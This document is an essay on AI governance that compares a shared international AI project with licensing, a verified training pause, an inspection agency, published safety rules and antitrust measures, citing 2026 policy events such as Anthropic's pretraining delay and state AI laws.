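A project that gives its models to everybody has a free-rider problem, because each country gains by letting the others pay.

Suppose ten similar countries consider a project that costs €30 billion, and an open model would be worth €5 billion to each of them. If all ten pay, each pays €3 billion and gains €2 billion overall. A country that stays out can still use the model, so it gains the full €5 billion. If four countries stay out, the other six pay €5 billion each and break even. If a fifth stays out, the rest would lose money by continuing. Each government would therefore like to be one of the four, and may put off signing until it sees who else commits.

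The incentive to underpay is even stronger if a bigger budget buys a better model. In the example, €30 billion produces €50 billion in benefits. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, an extra euro produces €1.67 in benefits for the group but only 17 cents for the country that pays it.

The usual remedy is to reserve some benefits for members. Suppose outsiders get the model a year late, when it is worth only €1 billion to them. A country now gains €2 billion by joining and €1 billion by staying out, so it joins. This works as long as the late version is worth less than €2 billion. Members therefore have a financial reason to delay release, even if they aren't worried about misuse. For the same reason, LAION's promise of openness for everyone makes its project harder to fund. Free Chinese models also weaken the remedy, because outsiders can use them while they wait.

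Members can also reserve computing time, jobs, contracts and votes for themselves. Forethought's draft treaty would give members a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips. The chips would be the strongest attraction, but only a project that included the United States and the main chip-producing countries could offer them.

Payment in kind makes joining easier. The draft treaty lets members contribute services or products, and MacAskill suggests that Taiwan might get cheaper shares in return for chip factories. A finance minister may prefer to send electricity, computing time or engineers, because the money stays at home. But members may start bargaining over who builds which part, as they did at ITER, so payment in kind is best limited to things that one country can supply whole, such as a data centre.

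A treaty can also require a set number of countries to ratify it before it takes effect. If all ten must ratify, no country can get the model without paying, but the last to ratify can demand special terms.

### What companies would give up

In a merger, the leading companies would have to hand over the unpublished methods their income depends on, and their investors would have to give up most of the future profit. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would pay for larger training runs at the companies that won the contract to build the AI, while the companies that lost would need permission for their largest training runs. A company's support for the plan may therefore depend on whether it expects to win the contract.

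Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the most prominent company leader to have spoken in favour of a joint project. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He replied "I think so", and said he had long imagined "an international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the world's best minds would take the final steps to AGI together, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But he said it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

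In a newsletter quoted by New Savanna, the journalist Robert Wright says Hassabis's offer to collaborate is easy to make, because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. The timing is also a problem, because Hassabis would start collaborating when AGI is close, which is when the companies' secrets would be worth most. He may well mean it, but his offer doesn't commit Google to anything yet.

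Companies that want to cooperate also face legal risks. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and this could include agreeing to slow down AI development. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case may fail, because companies can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. But it gives the companies' lawyers another reason to keep the companies from talking to each other.

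Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance might be enough for companies to compare safety tests, but a full merger of the leading developers would almost certainly need a law. An exemption also creates a risk that companies allowed to discuss when to release their models will use the same meetings to protect their prices. A government-run safety laboratory avoids much of this problem, because each company can make its own agreement with the laboratory without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

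### Which design faces the fewest refusals?

| Design | Whose cooperation it needs | Most likely refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Public rival with open models | Founding governments and chip suppliers | Governments that would rather use the results without paying |
| Partnership of bridge powers | Its members and American chip suppliers | Members that fear American retaliation |
| Single joint project | The United States, the leading companies, chip-producing countries and probably China | The United States or China |
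| Safety laboratory | Founding governments, and companies for the newest models | Companies that don't want to share their models |

A safety laboratory would not make the market less concentrated, but it is the project that governments and companies are least likely to refuse to join. It doesn't threaten the American lead or anyone's profits, and it can start with open-weight models if companies refuse to lend theirs. Free riding is less of a problem because the laboratory is cheap. If it cost €1 billion and its findings were worth €2 billion to one rich country, that country would gain by paying for it alone.

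A partnership of bridge powers is the next most feasible option. A few committed governments could start one without the others and without the companies' consent, but they would need the US government to keep allowing chip sales to them. A single joint project, by contrast, can fail if any one of several parties refuses to take part.

### What might change the politics?

A longer cut-off would do the most to make a partnership of bridge powers likely. The June suspension ended before most organisations depended on the models. A month later, the EU opened its tender for gigafactories with half the public money it had once hoped to raise. Governments would find it harder to carry on as before if they went several months without a model that their hospitals and armies already used. The effect would be greater if China had also closed its models by then.

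A disaster caused by AI would probably strengthen the case for a single joint project or for strict rules, because it would make racing look more dangerous to the countries that are ahead.

If evidence emerged that AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, the United States might accept partners to avoid a confrontation, as MacAskill hopes, or decide that the technology was too valuable to share. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. MacAskill expects political leaders to move quickly after a sudden change of mood, and drafted his treaty to give them a detailed plan to start from.

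## Is a shared project better than regulation or a pause?

Regulation would probably do more for safety than a public laboratory that competes with the companies, and it would cost far less. But it can't give a country a model that foreign governments can't switch off, so countries that mainly fear dependence still have a reason to build their own. A single joint project isn't really an alternative to regulation, because it works only if governments also ban everyone else from training frontier models.

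LAION proposed its laboratory as the alternative to slowing down. Governments have at least five other options, and the table compares their likely effects with those of the two main kinds of project.

| Policy | Concentration | Safety | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide pause | Depends on the level of the limit | Large gain if countries can check it | Frontier training stops |
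| Licensing | Little change, if it covers only very large training runs | Gain if regulators can judge the risk | Slower by the length of each review |
| Inspection agency with agreed limits | Little change between firms, more power for countries that control chips | As large as the limits allow | As slow as the limits require |
| Published safety rules with audits | Almost no change | Small gain | Almost no change |
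| Antitrust and access rules | Lower | No gain, and perhaps more race pressure | Slightly faster, if anything |
| Public rival | Lower prices and less dependence, if it keeps up | Small gain or small loss | Slightly faster, if anything |
| Single joint project | One developer | Large gain if the project is careful and has no rivals | The members decide |

### Would a pause make AI less safe?

A pause forbids developers from training models above some limit, for a fixed time or until they can continue safely. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that slowing down would harm both safety and progress. A pause would obviously slow progress while it lasted. Their claim about safety depends on their predictions that companies and states would carry on "in the dark" and that public researchers would lose the ability to examine advanced systems.

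The first prediction is plausible if only some developers stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to make it safe.

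Their draft treaty therefore covers the whole world. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². To enforce this, governments would find the existing AI chips, bring them into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 700,000 chip-hours.

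A thousand chips could do that in a month, for about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The world has the equivalent of about 17 million such chips, so inspectors would have to notice when 0.006% of them went missing. So secret work could continue under such a treaty, but only on a small scale and at the risk of sanctions or worse, since the draft allows members to disrupt forbidden projects. A country that hid a hundred thousand chips would be a much bigger threat to the treaty, but also much easier to detect.

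LAION's second prediction is weaker. Researchers could go on studying existing models, and would have more time to do so before the next one arrived. Public laboratories would lose the right to train large new models, and that loss would matter under a limit as low as MIRI's, which the MAGIC plan shares. But LAION is comparing a pause with a world in which public researchers can see what the companies are doing, whereas the leading companies already keep their methods and newest models private.

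So LAION is right about a pause that only the careful observe, but probably wrong about one that countries can verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a verified pause the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls would create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

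A pause's effect on concentration depends on where governments set the limit. If they froze training at today's frontier, everyone else could catch up with the leaders. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could legally train a new model with as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, which took about five times the limit. Companies that already sold bigger models could keep selling them and would face no new competitors. A strict pause might therefore protect the existing oligopoly unless governments also dealt with prices and access.

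### What Anthropic's delay shows

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment.

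Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But the AI Futures Project estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

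Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks even if, as the forecasters estimate, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, because its research continues and so does everyone else's. If every developer had stopped all research and training for the same six weeks, those capabilities would have arrived about 42 days later. The forecasters' estimate therefore doesn't show what a general pause would achieve.

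The delay shows that a leading company can hold back a training run and say so publicly, but not that rivals will follow. OpenAI had reportedly paused some frontier training in August and expected others to act similarly, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Segerie complained at the time that Anthropic had not announced even a symbolic pause. Outsiders also can't tell how much the new delay sets Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would have used its chips for later stages of training at this point in its cycle anyway.

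The delay gives some support to Schuhmann's prediction that companies would continue their research during a slowdown. Schuhmann argued against attempting one, but in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

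Amodei agrees with part of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. Amodei instead proposes that after training a much better model, a company wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

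Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate the effect with the AI Futures Project's own model. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

| Waiting period | Delay to superintelligence | Days gained per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 2.6 |
| 60 days | 126 days | 2.1 |

A wait gains more time than its own length because it applies to each new model in turn. The gain is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days even if every day of waiting still gained 2.1 days, and the table suggests that longer waits gain less per day. These figures all come from one group's model of how fast AI will speed up its own development, so the comparison between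 policies is more reliable than the number of days.

### Licences to train and release

Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before a large training run, before release, or both. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how licensing could grow out of duties that governments had already begun to impose. Companies that now notify the government of a large run would first have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. Later, they would need approval before starting the run. Regulators would also set security standards, require usage reports from data centres, and have independent testers examine each finished model before its release.

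Unlike a public project that competes with companies, licensing relieves race pressure within a country, because a company that waits for permission knows its domestic rivals have to wait too. But licensing does nothing about foreign developers, and it depends on regulators being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Amodei wants governments to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Lifland supports this, but doesn't see how officials could avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

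Under most proposals, the amount of compute determines who needs a licence, because regulators can know it in advance. Belfield reports that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold by 2024 and expects it to rise so that only a few systems are affected. But a licensing law with that threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes capability will keep depending on compute, and that it would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a great deal. Algorithms have improved that much, so the threshold should fall over time, or the law should also cover models that reach certain scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

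The United States now has something close to licensing without a law requiring it. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. Within weeks, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

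Thirty days is a short delay, and early access may well catch dangerous faults. But companies can't plan for criteria they haven't seen, and a government with this much discretion can favour one company over another. This arrangement also makes other countries more dependent on American officials, which strengthens the argument for a public model elsewhere.

### An agency to check agreed limits

An inspection agency would check that countries keep to limits they have agreed on, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Stewart (2023) explains in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that the IAEA's safeguards give countries confidence that others aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, an agency for AI would need to know where the largest data centres are and be able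 to inspect them.

It could do much of this without seeing what the chips are computing. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips. A chip busy with a secret training run may fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. The supply chain also helps, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear export-control group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

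Stewart doubts that the nuclear model suits AI. One reason for doubt is that training methods improve, so the same number of chips can train more powerful AI each year, while a kilogram of uranium stays as powerful as it was. An agency would therefore have to keep lowering its limits on chips, even if it counted them correctly. Brundage adds that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme shows why inspections alone would not prevent AI crises. Inspectors can report a breach, but governments still have to decide what to do about it.

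A good agency would do more for safety than a public rival, since it would act on all the leading developers at once. But it would not make frontier AI less concentrated, because the same few companies would still build the models. If access to chips depended on passing an inspection, the countries that supply the chips would also gain power over everyone else.

### Published rules and audits

Several American states have chosen the mildest kind of regulation. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53 has required published frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies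 15 days to report incidents. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws hardly slow companies down. They make it harder for a company to hide an accident or quietly abandon its own policy, but a company can still publish a weak policy and follow it. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes at its July 2026 run rate.

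Voluntary commitments are weaker still. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA said the call lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

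Audits could do more if the auditors worked inside the companies. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has started doing so. Studying the models that matter most would give outsiders some of the knowledge that supporters of a shared project hope to get from a public laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further on safety, and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

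### Do rules favour the largest companies?

LAION warned that broad safety rules might entrench the companies that already dominate, and there is good evidence that this can happen. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which firms supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar tools before and after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018.

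A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The rise came largely from Google and Facebook gaining relative to the rest. By the end of 2018 both overall effects had disappeared, but the change lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

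The EU's law applied to firms of every size, and a fixed cost weighs most on small ones. If an AI law costs each developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue pays 20% of it. One with $500 million pays 2%, and one with Anthropic's $65 billion pays 0.015%. This is why the New York and California laws set a threshold of $500 million in revenue for their main duties. (California still asks something of smaller frontier developers, such as reporting serious incidents.)

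A threshold removes most of the cost but still leaves large companies with some advantages. In the European study, websites dropped small suppliers, presumably because those suppliers seemed a legal risk. A hospital might likewise prefer an AI company with a published safety framework and an auditor's report, even if the law did not require either.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A public laboratory that gave its models away would have almost no revenue, so the duties New York imposes would not apply to it, however capable its models were. If governments build such a laboratory, they should find another way to hold it to the same safety rules as the companies.

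Licensing threatens small firms less than critics suggest, provided it covers only very large training runs. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and anyone who can afford that can also afford to write a safety case. At MIRI's lower limit of 10²², renting them costs about $14,000. Thousands of university groups and start-ups would need permission at that limit, and the paperwork could easily cost more than the training. Fear of entrenchment is therefore a much better argument against strict limits on small models than against supervising the biggest developers.

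### Rules against market power

Competition law is the obvious remedy if the problem is concentration. Antitrust authorities can block mergers, stop dominant firms from shutting out rivals, or in extreme cases break them up. Access rules require a company that controls something essential to offer it to others on fair terms.

In AI, access rules would be most useful for cloud computing, where some developers rent chips from their own competitors. Governments could require large cloud providers to treat outside developers no worse than their own, and to let customers switch providers without heavy charges. This would cost taxpayers little and would address a part of the industry that a public laboratory would barely affect. But these rules would not create another chipmaker like TSMC or increase the supply of scarce chips.

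These rules do nothing for safety by themselves. Splitting a leading developer in two would add a competitor to the race, as a public rival does. A duty to serve everyone would need an exception for criminals, or it would undo closed models' controls against misuse. A European authority could make an American company treat European customers fairly, but it could not protect those customers if the American government ordered the company to cut them off. Competition law is a cheaper way to lower prices than a public model, but a public model protects better against losing access.

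### The case that a CERN for AI is a distraction

The 2026 essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes the strongest case against a shared project. Its author is almost certainly Segerie, whose other posts defend the same thesis and thank the same colleague.

The essay considers three versions of a CERN for AI. Merging the companies and pausing everything else would make AI safer, but the companies' leaders would never agree. Even Mistral, which is far behind, would resist joining. A new public laboratory is politically realistic, but without a pause it would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. A centre for safety research is also feasible, but the essay argues that the world mostly lacks enforcement and political will, not research. Companies already ignore known good practice. In a related comment, Segerie complains that the EU has not fined any of the companies,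 even though incidents keep happening.

The essay proposes starting with a treaty on red lines, things nobody may do with AI, and adding an agency later to verify compliance. It points out that the EU passed its AI Act before anyone had worked out all the technical thresholds, and that countries strengthened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, step by step after agreeing on it. Red lines also have some support already, because companies have promised to define intolerable risks and the heads of three leading ones have called for international oversight.

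This argument is persuasive about safety, and it fits the race models, in which a laboratory that stays far behind changes almost nothing. But there are several objections to it.

The treaty and the merger are both difficult because they need the United States and China to take part and the leading companies to give up something valuable. Campaigners for red lines wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. In late November, the UN Secretary-General was still urging countries to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A treaty is easier than a merger because companies could carry on with permitted work, but it isn't obviously feasible.

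Research and enforcement also depend on each other. Juijn and colleagues call trustworthy AI an unsolved challenge, and a regulator can't enforce a standard that nobody knows how to test. Segerie concedes that evaluating models is extremely messy and that some of the research needed for the EU's rules has been slow to appear. Segerie proposes simpler rules, such as a limit on compute, which regulators can enforce without understanding the model. Such rules work for a pause, but governments need better tests if they want to allow some frontier models and stop others. A shared safety laboratory would be a sensible place to develop those tests.

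The essay also judges the proposals almost entirely by safety. Many governments that want a public model are worried about losing access or paying too much. A treaty on red lines wouldn't help them with either, and might give them less choice of supplier. The essay acknowledges that the CERN idea is popular mainly in European industrial policy. If the idea disappeared, money for data centres would probably not go to treaty negotiators. It is therefore fair to call the idea a distraction for campaigners whose main aim is safety, but less fair for a German finance minister.

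### Combining rules with a project

Belfield would build four institutions that support each other:

1. National laws would regulate frontier training and release.
2. An international agency would harmonise those laws and check that countries enforce them.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only countries in good standing with the agency import the most advanced chips.
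4. The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together in a public-private partnership.

The plan relies on control of chips for enforcement. Companies that refuse oversight and countries that refuse inspection would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run. Belfield had already paired an inspection agency with a central project in earlier work, for which the Future of Life Institute recommended a $15,000 grant. The later version adds steps for establishing both. Governments would register chips, give them unique identity numbers and audit them at random. The allied project would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

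Belfield expects the plan to take years or even decades. Most of its steps are useful even if the later ones never happen. For example, a chip registry helps catch smugglers whether or not an allied project exists. But decades would be too long if AI starts speeding up its own development within a few years. The order of the steps also creates a political problem, because China would have to accept inspection and chip controls while its rivals built a joint project without it.

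Scher and colleagues would halt development first. They think nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make superintelligence safe. A joint project wouldn't know either. Removing its competitors would give it time, but it would still be trying to build the superintelligence they fear. Their halt could last for decades, although they also describe a way to phase it in. Lifland takes a position in between, arguing that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

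All these plans need a way to stop unauthorised training, and so does every serious proposal for a single joint project. A merged project would start only about four months ahead, so outsiders would overtake it if it spent a year on safety. To get the breathing room that Brundage wants, it needs licensing and an inspection agency, with a legal limit on everyone else's training, a record of where the chips are, and penalties.

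Once governments have built that system, they can decide who may train above the limit. They could allow nobody, which is MIRI's halt; several supervised companies, which is licensing and keeps some competition; or one international project, which is a merger with all the dangers of a monopoly. Most of the reduction in race pressure would come from the ban on training above the limit outside the project. The project would add a place where countries could continue frontier work together, and a share in the results for those that gave up their own projects.

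Governments can build a public rival without restricting anybody. They could still combine it with regulation by making the public laboratory apply for the same licences as the companies and admit the same inspectors. A regulator might then refuse to let LAION publish its best model. That would conflict with the project's founding principle of openness, but it would also settle who decides which models are too dangerous to release, a question the petition left open.
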